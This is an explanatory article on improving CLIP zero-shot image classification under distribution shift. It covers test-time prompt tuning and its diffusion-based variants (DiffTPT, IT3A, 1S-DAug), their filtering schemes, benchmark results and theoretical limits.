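# Diffusion-generated views at test time for zero-shot image classifiers

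## Zero-shot classifiers, distribution shift and test-time prompt tuning

A conventional image classifier learns a fixed set of classes from labelled examples. A zero-shot classifier takes a list of class names at the time of use and sorts images among them without any labelled examples. Zero-shot classifiers lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images in style, source or content. One proposed remedy uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce varied versions of each test image. An optimiser then uses these versions to adjust the text around the class names before the classifier classifies the image. Generating the extra images takes computing time, and some of them show the wrong thing, so the method must improve accuracy enough to justify both drawbacks.

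### How CLIP classifies an image

Most of the work on this remedy uses OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, a survey by Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), still lists CLIP as the most widely used model of its kind. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between every image and its own caption and lowered it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) After training,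 the embedding of a dog photo is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" than to that of "a photo of a cat".

That is enough to build a classifier. The user puts each of $K$ class names into a template such as "a photo of a [class]". The text encoder turns the $K$ sentences into embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$, the image encoder turns the image $x$ into an embedding $f$, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

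$$p(y_i \mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(t_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(t_j,f)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax separates nearly equal similarities. CLIP learned its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, the softmax turns cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22 into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

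The sentence embeddings replace the learned weights of a conventional classifier, so changing the wording changes the classifier. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which on its own could mean a dog or an athlete. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the template "A photo of a [class]." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

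The experiments repeatedly use two versions of CLIP's image encoder, known as backbones: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-B/16 is more accurate on every natural-shift benchmark described below. CLIP's ResNet-50 has the same basic design as the ordinary ResNet-50 that many laboratories train on ImageNet labels, but it is a different model with different weaknesses.

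### What the benchmarks change

CLIP is more robust to distribution shift than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it. When they fitted a supervised classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The labels helped little beyond the dataset they came from, which is a good reason to look for ways of adapting CLIP without labels.

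Four test sets, the natural-shift benchmarks, keep ImageNet's classes (or 200 of them) and change the pictures.

- **ImageNet-V2** changes as little as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure, down to the photo-sharing site, the period of upload and the instructions to the labellers, and gathered 10,000 new photographs. Existing classifiers still scored 11 to 14 points lower on them, which the authors put down to slightly harder images.
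- **ImageNet-A** changes the difficulty. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded real photographs and threw out every one that an ordinary ResNet-50 got right on any of ten crops. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and the authors picked 80 of those by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. People get about 90% of them right.
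- **ImageNet-R** changes the style. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 classes. The error rate of an ordinary ResNet-50 is 7.9% on photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** takes away colour and most texture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched for black-and-white images with the query "sketch of" and each class name, and kept 50 per class for all 1,000 classes. Where a class fell short they flipped and rotated the sketches they had.

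All four benchmarks measure a shift away from ImageNet, but CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Its 400 million web images almost certainly include plenty of cartoons and sketches, so these benchmarks are a smaller shift for CLIP than their names imply. Handwritten digits are a clearer case of unfamiliar images. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing like them in the training data, and CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple regression on the raw pixels did.

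The ten cross-dataset benchmarks instead test whether a method still works when the subject and the list of classes change. They cover flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, food, scenes, textures, human actions, satellite images and general objects. Many require fine distinctions, such as telling 100 variants of aircraft apart. CLIP's accuracy varies widely across them. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ViT-B/16 scored 94% on the general objects of Caltech101, 42% on the ten kinds of land use in the satellite set EuroSAT, and 24% on aircraft.

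### Test-time prompt tuning, step by step

A program can search for a better prompt. The text encoder represents "a photo of a" as four vectors of 512 numbers each. Prompt tuning adjusts those numbers by gradient descent and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The resulting vectors need not correspond to real words. Early versions, such as CoOp and CoCoOp, learned the vectors from labelled images, which ties the prompt to that dataset. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which tunes the prompt on a single unlabelled image, the one the classifier is about to label.

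TPT has no label for the test image, so it needs another target for tuning the prompt. Shu and colleagues assume that a robust classifier should not change its answer when the input changes slightly. They therefore make altered versions of the test image, called views, and tune the prompt until the predictions for those views agree.

1. The program makes 63 random crops of the image, resizes them and adds the original, which gives 64 views.
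2. CLIP computes a prediction for every view, using the prompt "a photo of a".
3. The program computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how spread out it is over the classes, and keeps the tenth of the views with the lowest entropy, about six of them. This is confidence selection. It exists because a random crop can cut away the object altogether.
4. The program averages the predictions for the views it kept.
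5. One gradient step changes the four prompt vectors so as to lower the entropy of that average.
6. CLIP classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt.
7. The prompt goes back to "a photo of a" before the next image arrives, so nothing carries over from one image to another.

For the cross-dataset benchmarks, Shu and colleagues replaced plain crops with AugMix, which combines several simple edits. They kept the other steps the same.

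In symbols, write $\theta$ for the prompt vectors and $S$ for the set of views that confidence selection keeps. The objective is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta} H(\bar p_\theta),\qquad \bar p_\theta=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log q_i$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th view and $H$ is the entropy. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the probability is even across all $K$ classes. With three classes and natural logarithms the maximum is about 1.10.

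An example with invented numbers shows how the averaging works. Suppose the image is a photo of a dog, the classes are dog, cat and fox, and there are two views. View A shows the whole dog, while view B shows a patch of its fur and a lot of carpet.

| | Dog | Cat | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| View B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.24 | 0.185 | 0.97 |

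View B alone gives cat as the top class, but the average puts much more weight on dog. With a second view just like B, the average would still put 0.47 on dog and 0.29 on cat, although a majority vote would give cat. An uncertain prediction spreads its weight over all the classes, so it shifts the average only slightly towards any of them.

The gradient step has to lower the entropy of the average by moving probability towards the class that already leads, which here is dog because view A is confident in it. Both views contribute gradients that raise the score for dog, but view B's contribution is more than twice as large because view A's prediction has little room left to move. If the step took view A to (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) and view B to (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), the entropy of the average would fall from 0.97 to 0.83 and both views would favour dog.

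With 64 views to choose from, confidence selection would probably discard view B before averaging, but it would keep a view that is confidently wrong. A crop with the prediction (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) has an entropy of 0.23, lower than view A's, and averaging it with view A puts cat ahead of dog by 0.515 to 0.465. The gradient step would then push the prediction towards cat. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Data Augmentation with Diffusions for Effective Test-time Prompt Tuning*, object to TPT on the grounds that low entropy does not guarantee that a view belongs to the right class. This objection matters more when the views are newly generated images.

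### What TPT gained

Shu and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in per cent, against CLIP with the fixed prompt "a photo of a".

| Benchmark | ResNet-50: CLIP | ResNet-50: TPT | ViT-B/16: CLIP | ViT-B/16: TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.41 | 54.70 | 60.86 | 63.45 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.83 | 26.67 | 47.87 | 54.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.15 | 59.11 | 73.98 | 77.06 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.37 | 35.09 | 46.09 | 47.94 |
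| Natural-shift average | 40.69 | 43.89 | 57.20 | 60.81 |
| Cross-dataset average | 55.82 | 57.66 | 63.58 | 65.10 |

TPT improves the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 3.6 points on average under natural shift and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. With ResNet-50, the gains are 3.2 and 4.8 points. These gains are not due to chance, since the natural-shift average for ViT-B/16 had a standard deviation of 0.06 points over three runs with different random seeds. Sheng and colleagues re-ran TPT in their own framework and got natural-shift averages of 60.80% for ViT-B/16 and 43.83% for ResNet-50.

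However, nearly half of TPT's total gain with ViT-B/16 comes from ImageNet-A, and the mean gain on the other three benchmarks is about 2.5 points. The fixed single prompt is also a fairly weak baseline. Averaging 80 templates adds no computation per image once the text embeddings are stored, and it reaches 59.42% under natural shift with ViT-B/16, only 1.4 points below TPT. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the 80 templates beat TPT with both backbones.

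TPT's gains were smaller and less even on the cross-dataset benchmarks. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on pets fell from 88.25% to 87.79%. On EuroSAT, TPT reached 42.44%, compared with 50.42% for the 80 templates. TPT still averaged 65.10%, slightly above the 64.63% of CoCoOp, which used 16 labelled ImageNet images per class.

Shu and colleagues also tested the method's design choices, using ResNet-50 and the natural-shift benchmarks. Tuning the prompt worked better than tuning the text encoder, the image encoder or the whole model, and tuning the image encoder worked worst. Confidence selection accounted for 1.6 of the 3.2 points gained, and for 3.0 of the 4.8 points on ImageNet-A. Eight views were enough for a gain of more than 2 points, and accuracy levelled off at around 64 views. A second gradient step added 0.4 points, and further steps added nothing significant.

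Averaging the predictions for the views without tuning gave 38.87%, below unmodified CLIP, and a majority vote gave 41.57%, against 43.89% for TPT. Both baselines used all the views, including crops that had missed the object, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gradient step from that of confidence selection. Later work casts doubt on whether the gradient step itself contributes much.

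### How a diffusion model makes an image

Every view in TPT is a simple edit of one photograph, whereas a diffusion model can generate new pictures by removing noise. The standard design goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Ho and colleagues. During training, a fixed schedule adds a little random noise to real images at each of many steps until nothing of the picture remains. The survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes this process and gives a single formula for the noisy image after $t$ steps, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives the training loss as the distance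 between the predicted noise and the true noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats until a clean picture is left. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

Without conditioning, a diffusion model could generate a picture of anything in its training data. Conditioning gives the network an additional input at every step that describes the picture, usually the embedding of a caption. Because the captions matched the pictures during training, the network has learned to remove noise so that what remains fits the caption. Stable Diffusion, the generator that Feng and colleagues used, takes its caption embeddings from CLIP's text encoder. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so the embedding of a test image can replace that of a caption, and the generator then produces pictures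 that resemble the test image without needing its class name. The embedding fixes only what CLIP encoded about the image, so the pose, background, lighting and sometimes the object can change with each draw of noise.

### Why crops run short of variety

Feng and colleagues argue that TPT's views are too much alike. A crop of a photograph of a dog on a carpet contains the same dog, carpet and light as the original. Confidence selection narrows the range further, because the views it keeps are mostly crops of the object itself. In their account, the prompt then overfits to the incidental details of one photograph instead of adapting to the kind of image that the photograph represents. Their follow-up paper, *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* (2024), repeats the argument almost unchanged.

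The plateau at 64 views is consistent with this diagnosis, since more crops of the same pixels add little new information. But the plateau does not prove it, because an average over random views would eventually stabilize however varied the views were. To address the lack of variety, Feng and colleagues proposed DiffTPT, which adds generated views to the crops so that the prompt also has to fit a similar dog in another pose and on different ground.

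## How generated images enter test-time prompt tuning

Like TPT, DiffTPT makes views of the test image, selects the confident ones and tunes the prompt on their average prediction. Feng and colleagues generated half the views with a diffusion model, added a second filter, and let the optimiser take four steps instead of one. They don't specify which views pass through which filter, or which encoder feeds the image generator. The encoder matters more, because it could account for part of any accuracy gain independently of visual variety.

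### Generating views without knowing the class

DiffTPT conditions the generator on the test image's embedding instead of a caption. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) had already tried this when using Stable Diffusion to make extra training data for ImageNet classifiers. It compared three kinds of input to the generator: a caption containing the class name, CLIP's embedding of a real image, and a heavily noised real image with a caption. The first and third require a label, which the training images had. Only the second, which DiffTPT uses, works from an image alone.

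In symbols, the $n$-th generated view of the test image $x$ is

$$x_n=G(f(x),\epsilon_n),\qquad \epsilon_n\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad n=1,\dots,63$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding, $\epsilon_n$ is a fresh draw of random noise, and $G$ is the generator's whole denoising run. All 63 images share one embedding and differ only in the noise. The generator never receives the pixels of the test image.

The symbol $z_0$ can mislead readers because it has two meanings. Bansal and Grover use it for the compressed copy of a picture that Stable Diffusion works on, which a decoder expands at the end. Feng and colleagues use it for the CLIP embedding. A generator that started from a lightly noised compressed copy would preserve much of the original composition, but one that receives only the embedding can change it completely.

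The images are also generated before any tuning. The instructions in Feng and colleagues' code repository, *DiffTPT* (2023), give one command for generating and saving the images for a dataset and another for tuning the prompt. The prompt being tuned therefore has no influence on the images.

### The procedure

For each test image, DiffTPT runs as follows.

1. An image encoder turns the test image into an embedding, and Stable Diffusion generates 63 images from it.
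2. The program makes 64 crop views, as in TPT. Together with the original, that gives 128 images.
3. CLIP computes a prediction for every view, using the prompt "a photo of a".
4. The similarity filter ranks the generated views by their cosine similarity to the test image and keeps the top 80%.
5. Confidence selection keeps the 30% of views with the lowest entropy. TPT kept 10%.
6. The program averages the remaining predictions. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, changes the four prompt vectors so as to lower the entropy of the average, and does so four times at a learning rate of 0.005.
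7. CLIP classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, and the next image starts again from "a photo of a".

Adam rescales the gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how much each step changes the prompt. Four steps can move each of the prompt's 2,048 numbers by roughly 0.02 at most. Feng and colleagues chose four steps because accuracy stopped improving after that. In their tests, TPT did best with a single step, although Shu and colleagues had measured a small gain from a second step.

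The objective is the same as TPT's, except that the average now has two conditions attached:

$$\bar p_\theta=\frac{1}{\rho_H\,\rho_C\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[H(p_n)\le h]\;\mathbb 1[c_n>\delta]\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)$$

$p_n$ is CLIP's prediction for view $n$, and $c_n$ is the view's cosine similarity to the test image. Each $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a view counts only if it meets both conditions. The program sets the thresholds $h$ and $\delta$ so that 30% of the views pass the entropy condition ($\rho_H=0.3$) and 80% pass the similarity condition ($\rho_C=0.8$). Feng and colleagues write the cosine similarity as if it compared the images themselves, but they presumably mean the images' CLIP embeddings.

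The second condition, the similarity filter, is meant to catch views that pass confidence selection because they produce a confident prediction, even though that prediction is wrong for the original image. If the generator turns the dog into a fox in the snow, the filter can remove the picture if its embedding is further from the original's than those of most other generated views.

Both thresholds are relative, however, so the similarity filter discards about 13 of the 63 generated images whether they are all faithful or nearly all wrong. If 40 showed the wrong animal, at least 27 of those would pass. With an absolute threshold, the number discarded would depend on how well generation had gone for each test image, but someone would have to choose one value that suits flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs.

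### How many views survive

The formula sums over only the generated views that pass both filters. If the filters are applied in sequence, the similarity filter keeps 50 of the 63 images and the entropy filter then keeps 15 of those. If both thresholds are computed on all 63 images, 50 pass the similarity filter and 19 pass the entropy filter, so the number passing both could be anywhere from 6 to 19. The divisor $\rho_H\rho_C N$ is about 15, which is correct in the second case only if the two filters are unrelated. If all 19 low-entropy images also passed the similarity filter, the averaged "probabilities" would add up to 1.26. The simplest fix is to divide by the number of views that pass both filters.

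The crop views make the count harder to determine. Feng and colleagues state that they combine both kinds of view but don't give a formula, so three readings are possible.

| Reading | Generated views kept | Crop views kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters on generated views; entropy alone on crops | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Similarity on generated views only; entropy on crops only | 50 | 19 | 69 |
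| Similarity on generated views, then one entropy ranking of everything left | 0 to 34 | 0 to 34 | 34 |

When Feng and colleagues discuss the two ratios, they tie entropy to the crops and similarity to the generated images, which matches the second row. But their supplement contradicts that row, because it shows some generated images that only the entropy test rejected, some that only the similarity test rejected, and some that both rejected. The first or third row is therefore more likely.

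Those two rows give the same total but can behave quite differently. In the first, generated images always make up a little under half of the average. In the third, the mix depends on which views CLIP is most confident about. A generator tends to put one clear object in the middle, and CLIP might be more confident about such pictures than about random crops of a cluttered photograph. Generated images could then replace real ones in the average, and a systematic error in generation would have more influence on the prompt.

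### Which encoder feeds the generator

Feng and colleagues use the symbol $f$ for both the classifier's image encoder and the encoder that feeds the generator. Taken literally, this means the classifier's own embedding, from ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, goes into what they call "Stable Diffusion-V2". That seems inconsistent with how these models work. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 on caption embeddings from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. Each CLIP-type model learns its own embedding space, so an embedding from one is of little use to a generator trained on another's. The sizes don't always match either, since ViT-B/16 produces 512 numbers and Stable Diffusion 2 expects 1,024.

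Even when the models match, a second obstacle is that Stable Diffusion normally receives a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the caption. CLIP's training aligns only one summary vector for a picture with one for a caption. Bansal and Grover note that this alignment lets CLIP's text and image embeddings "in principle" stand in for each other, but getting good pictures from a single image embedding takes further training of the generator, and Feng and colleagues describe none.

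A better clue is in the code for *DiffTPT*, where the instructions refer the reader to Bansal and Grover's repository, *Generative Robustness*, for details of the generation step. Both sets of instructions use the same software environment, PyTorch version and five-GPU setting, and their generation commands have nearly the same form. Bansal and Grover's repository contains a script that generates images from images alone. In their paper, they trace that method to the image-variation pipeline in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library.

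According to the library's documentation page, Hugging Face's *Image variation*, the pipeline uses a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned by Justin Pinkney of the cloud company Lambda. He replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and trained the generator to work with the new input, according to Lambda's *Stable Diffusion Image Variations Model Card*. For the first 46,000 steps he updated only the layers that receive the conditioning input, and then he trained the whole denoising network for another 50,000. Lambda labels the result "Version 2".

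The "Stable Diffusion-V2" in the DiffTPT paper may therefore be the second version of Lambda's model, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, rather than Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2. If so, the generator takes its input from ViT-L/14 regardless of the classifier's backbone. The example command in Feng and colleagues' instructions is consistent with this, since it specifies a dataset and an output folder but no backbone. However, none of these sources names the encoder that DiffTPT used, so this remains unconfirmed.

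The answer affects what the accuracy figures mean, because ViT-L/14 is larger and more accurate than ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. Suppose ResNet-50 scores "dog" and "fox" about equally for a dim photograph, while ViT-L/14 encodes it clearly as a dog. The generator then produces dozens of well-lit dogs, which ResNet-50 recognises easily, and tuning moves the prompt towards "dog". The improvement would come from the larger encoder's embedding of the photograph, which influences ResNet-50 through the generated images. A comparison between TPT and DiffTPT can't separate this effect from the benefit of varied views. A more informative baseline would classify the test image directly with the generator's encoder, which takes one pass through that network and no image generation.

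If the generator uses the classifier's own embedding as input, an error in that embedding, such as encoding the dog as a fox, carries over to all 63 pictures. The similarity filter would offer little protection, because it compares embeddings from the same encoder.

Two warnings in Lambda's model card also matter for reproducing DiffTPT by this route. First, the longer training appears to have made the model memorise some common images. Given Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, the second version nearly reproduces the painting, and views like that add no more variety than a crop does. Second, the model needs input images resized without anti-aliasing, the smoothing that most software applies when it shrinks an image. Lambda calls the missing smoothing an oversight during training and reports that it makes a big difference to the output. The pipeline applies the smoothing automatically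 when it is given an ordinary image.

### IT3A: fewer images, more templates

Generating 63 pictures for every test image takes a lot of computation, and methods of this kind lose accuracy when they have only a few views. Feng's group developed IT3A to make better use of a small number of pictures, and published it in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025 as *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation*.

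IT3A varies the text as well as the image. Stable Diffusion generates 7 images in the same way as before, and GPT-4 writes 7 alternatives to the template "a photo of a [class]". IT3A then pairs every image with every template, which makes 49 pairs, or 64 with the original image and template included. CLIP makes a prediction for each pair by comparing the image with every class name placed in that template.

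*Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* gives a sample instruction for GPT-4 to write eight templates for the ImageNet dataset, each ending with the class name. The instruction doesn't depend on the test image, so a user could request the templates once and reuse them for the whole dataset. Feng's group note that another language model could replace GPT-4. The templates serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's 80 hand-written ones, so CLIP with several templates is a fairer baseline for IT3A than CLIP with one.

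#### An adapter in place of the prompt

Using several templates creates a difficulty for prompt tuning. The optimiser in DiffTPT adjusts the vectors of one particular phrase, "a photo of a", and has no natural way to start from seven phrases at once. Feng's group therefore left the text alone and tuned a small network on the image side, a design called CLIP-Adapter. It takes the image embedding $e$ and returns a corrected one:

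$$e'=\beta\,A(e)+(1-\beta)\,e$$

$A$ is the adapter and $\beta$ sets how much of its output to mix in. CLIP then compares $e'$ with the text embeddings as usual. Feng's group chose two layers for the adapter after trying between one and eight. The first layer shrinks the embedding to a quarter of its length, and the second restores the original length. For ViT-B/16, the embedding goes from 512 numbers to 128 and back, which takes about 131,000 weights, 64 times the number of values in DiffTPT's prompt.

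The two methods also start differently, DiffTPT from a sensible English phrase and IT3A's adapter from random weights. At first, therefore, $A(e)$ carries no useful correction, and the prediction relies on the unchanged share of the embedding. IT3A then uses four AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.005 to make the adapter useful for this single image. How much harm the random start can do depends on $\beta$, which Feng's group do not include in their list of settings.

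Instead of starting randomly, another variant starts from an adapter trained on 16 labelled ImageNet images per class. This variant is no longer purely zero-shot, so its accuracy belongs in a separate comparison.

#### Filtering on class scores

Pairing introduces a new kind of error, in which a faithful image is matched with an unsuitable template, such as a photograph with a phrase about a drawing. The image embedding alone can't reveal this, so IT3A compares class scores. For each pair, it computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's scores for the $K$ classes and the scores for the original image with the original template, then keeps the 80% of pairs with the highest similarity. Confidence selection keeps 30% of those, as before, which leaves about 12 of 49 pairs, or 15 of 64. Feng's group also mention adding crop views to the pool. Seven crops would give 15 images and 120 pairs, of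 which about 29 would remain.

Cosine similarity does little to separate lists of CLIP scores, because the scores are all positive and close together. If the two lists in a pair score three classes 28, 26 and 22 and then 22, 26 and 28, their top classes differ, but their cosine similarity is still 0.98. A fixed threshold would have to be very close to 1 to reject this pair. Keeping a fixed share of the pairs avoids this problem, because it depends only on how the pairs rank by similarity.

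Comparing class scores, as IT3A does, has an advantage over comparing embeddings, as DiffTPT does. CLIP's embedding reflects style and background as well as the object, so a generated painting of the right dog may lie far from the original photograph. DiffTPT's filter would tend to discard the painting, even though the purpose of generating images was to add that sort of variety. The painting's class scores may hardly differ from the photograph's, in which case IT3A keeps it.

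But IT3A's comparison also ties the outcome more closely to CLIP's initial prediction. If CLIP initially ranks cat above dog for a photo of a dog, pairs that produce the same ranking get the highest similarity, so the filter selects them over pairs that would correct the mistake. DiffTPT's filter has some of this bias too, since similar embeddings usually produce similar predictions, but the bias is more direct in IT3A because its filter compares the scores that determine the answer.

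### Starting from a noisy copy of the test image

Later work on CLIP, such as *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026), still compares its methods with DiffTPT. In *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026), Bai, Shu and colleagues present 1S-DAug, a different way to generate views of a single image. They say they are the first to study generated views at test time from one input image alone, although DiffTPT did this in 2023.

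Their method starts from the test image itself and not from pure noise.

1. The program distorts the image with a rotation, a stretch, a shift, a change of perspective or a flip.
2. It adds noise to the distorted image, using the usual diffusion formula, but stops partway. Bai and colleagues set the noise level to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A diffusion model removes the noise while receiving an encoding of the original, undistorted image as its condition. A text prompt is optional.
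4. The classifier averages the embeddings of the original and the generated views. The original gets half the weight, and the generated views share the other half.

Simpler editing methods such as SDEdit add noise to a picture and then remove it. A little noise barely changes the picture, but a lot can turn the object into something else. 1S-DAug avoids this problem by distorting the image before adding partial noise. The distortion supplies a new pose or layout, the noise hides the stretched edges and other damage, and the condition pulls the result back towards the original object. Some of the test image's coarse structure can survive the noise, whereas DiffTPT has no direct way to carry that structure into its generated views.

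This method averages the images without an entropy objective, filter or gradient step. A bad generated image therefore always enters the average, but the original image's fixed weight of one half limits its effect. In DiffTPT, the original has no fixed weight during tuning and influences the result mainly because CLIP classifies it at the end.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on few-shot classification, in which a classifier gets only a few labelled pictures of each new class. In the hardest setting, the classifier chose among five classes after being given one example of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on miniImagenet, a small subset of ImageNet, for two standard few-shot classifiers that use the same 12-layer network.

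| Generated views | ProtoNet | FEAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.01 | 63.31 |
| 1 | 62.90 | 67.08 |
| 2 | 64.61 | 69.04 |
| 3 | 64.94 | 69.25 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.65 points, so the first two views clearly help and the third adds nothing measurable. On the larger tieredImagenet, two views raised ProtoNet from 65.28% to 70.32% and FEAT from 68.28% to 73.18%. With five labelled examples per class, one view still added between 2.6 and 4.1 points. Across all their experiments, Bai and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 20%.

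These gains are larger than TPT's average gain under natural shift, but a helper model can improve results much more easily in this setting. The 12-layer network learned only from the training portion of each few-shot dataset, whereas a general-purpose diffusion model learned from a far wider range of images. As with DiffTPT, the generated pictures may pass on what the larger model recognises in the image. CLIP already has broad knowledge, so there is less for them to add.

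Bai and colleagues left CLIP out of their main experiments because its classes come from language, which would have introduced a confounding factor. The averaging step could easily be applied to CLIP by comparing the averaged embedding directly with the text embeddings, but their results don't establish whether it would help. A few-shot classifier compares images with labelled examples, so an unusual pose or background in a single example can cause errors. Zero-shot classification uses class names instead, and averaging over poses does nothing to correct a name that CLIP represents poorly.

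## What theory predicts about generated views

DiffTPT's generator receives the test image's embedding and random noise. The noise is independent of the image, so the generated views can contain no information about its true class beyond what the embedding carries. Theory also gives conditions under which averaging many views helps, and gives reason to doubt that tuning the prompt on that average changes many of the classifier's answers.

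### What a generated view can contain

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $Y$ be the true class, $X$ the test image, $E$ the embedding that goes into the generator, and $X_1,\dots,X_{63}$ the generated views. Each view depends only on $E$ and on noise that is independent of the image and its class, so

$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_{63})\le I(Y;E)\le I(Y;X)$$

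By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. This limit applies to all 63 views taken together, so generating more views doesn't remove it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for accuracy with two classes. An ideal classifier that knows the true class probabilities makes at least as many errors on processed images as on the originals. The reasoning also applies to more classes, because processing an image and then classifying the result is itself a way of classifying the original.

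Generated views could help CLIP in several ways because CLIP is far from ideal. The generator's weights encode what dogs look like from other angles and in better light, so it may produce pictures that CLIP classifies more reliably. If the generator is fed by a stronger encoder than CLIP's, $E$ can also contain more information about the class than CLIP's own embedding does, though it is unconfirmed whether DiffTPT uses such an encoder. CLIP also makes imperfect use of its own embedding. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points by training a supervised classifier on CLIP's embeddings, so the embeddings contained information that classification with class names had missed.

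Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise meaning to information that a particular predictor can use. They measure it relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of available predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[A](Y)\big]$$

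Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when given $A$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity without $A$. If the family includes every possible predictor, the measure equals mutual information. If the family is limited, processing $A$ can increase the measure. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but a language model can predict the label only from the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learned features: they create no new information and only make existing information easier to use. A generator that turns the embedding of a murky photograph into a clear picture of a dog might likewise make existing information easier for CLIP to use.

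Such gains are possible even for a good classifier. Turgeman and Tirer study one that estimates the centres of two Gaussian clusters from a few labelled examples and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. For any finite number of examples, projecting the data onto fewer dimensions lowers the error, as long as the projection keeps the direction that separates the clusters. For clusters four standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions, with ten examples of each, their formula gives an error of about 30%, which falls to 10% after a projection onto 100 dimensions. With unlimited examples, the error would be 2.3% with or without the projection.

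Turgeman and Tirer's classifier, however, learns from the processed data, whereas CLIP stays fixed. They consider it obvious that processing should help a fixed classifier under distribution shift if it brings the test data closer to the training data. Generated views might do that by looking more like ordinary web pictures than the test image does, but faithful views of an unusual sketch would be unusual sketches too.

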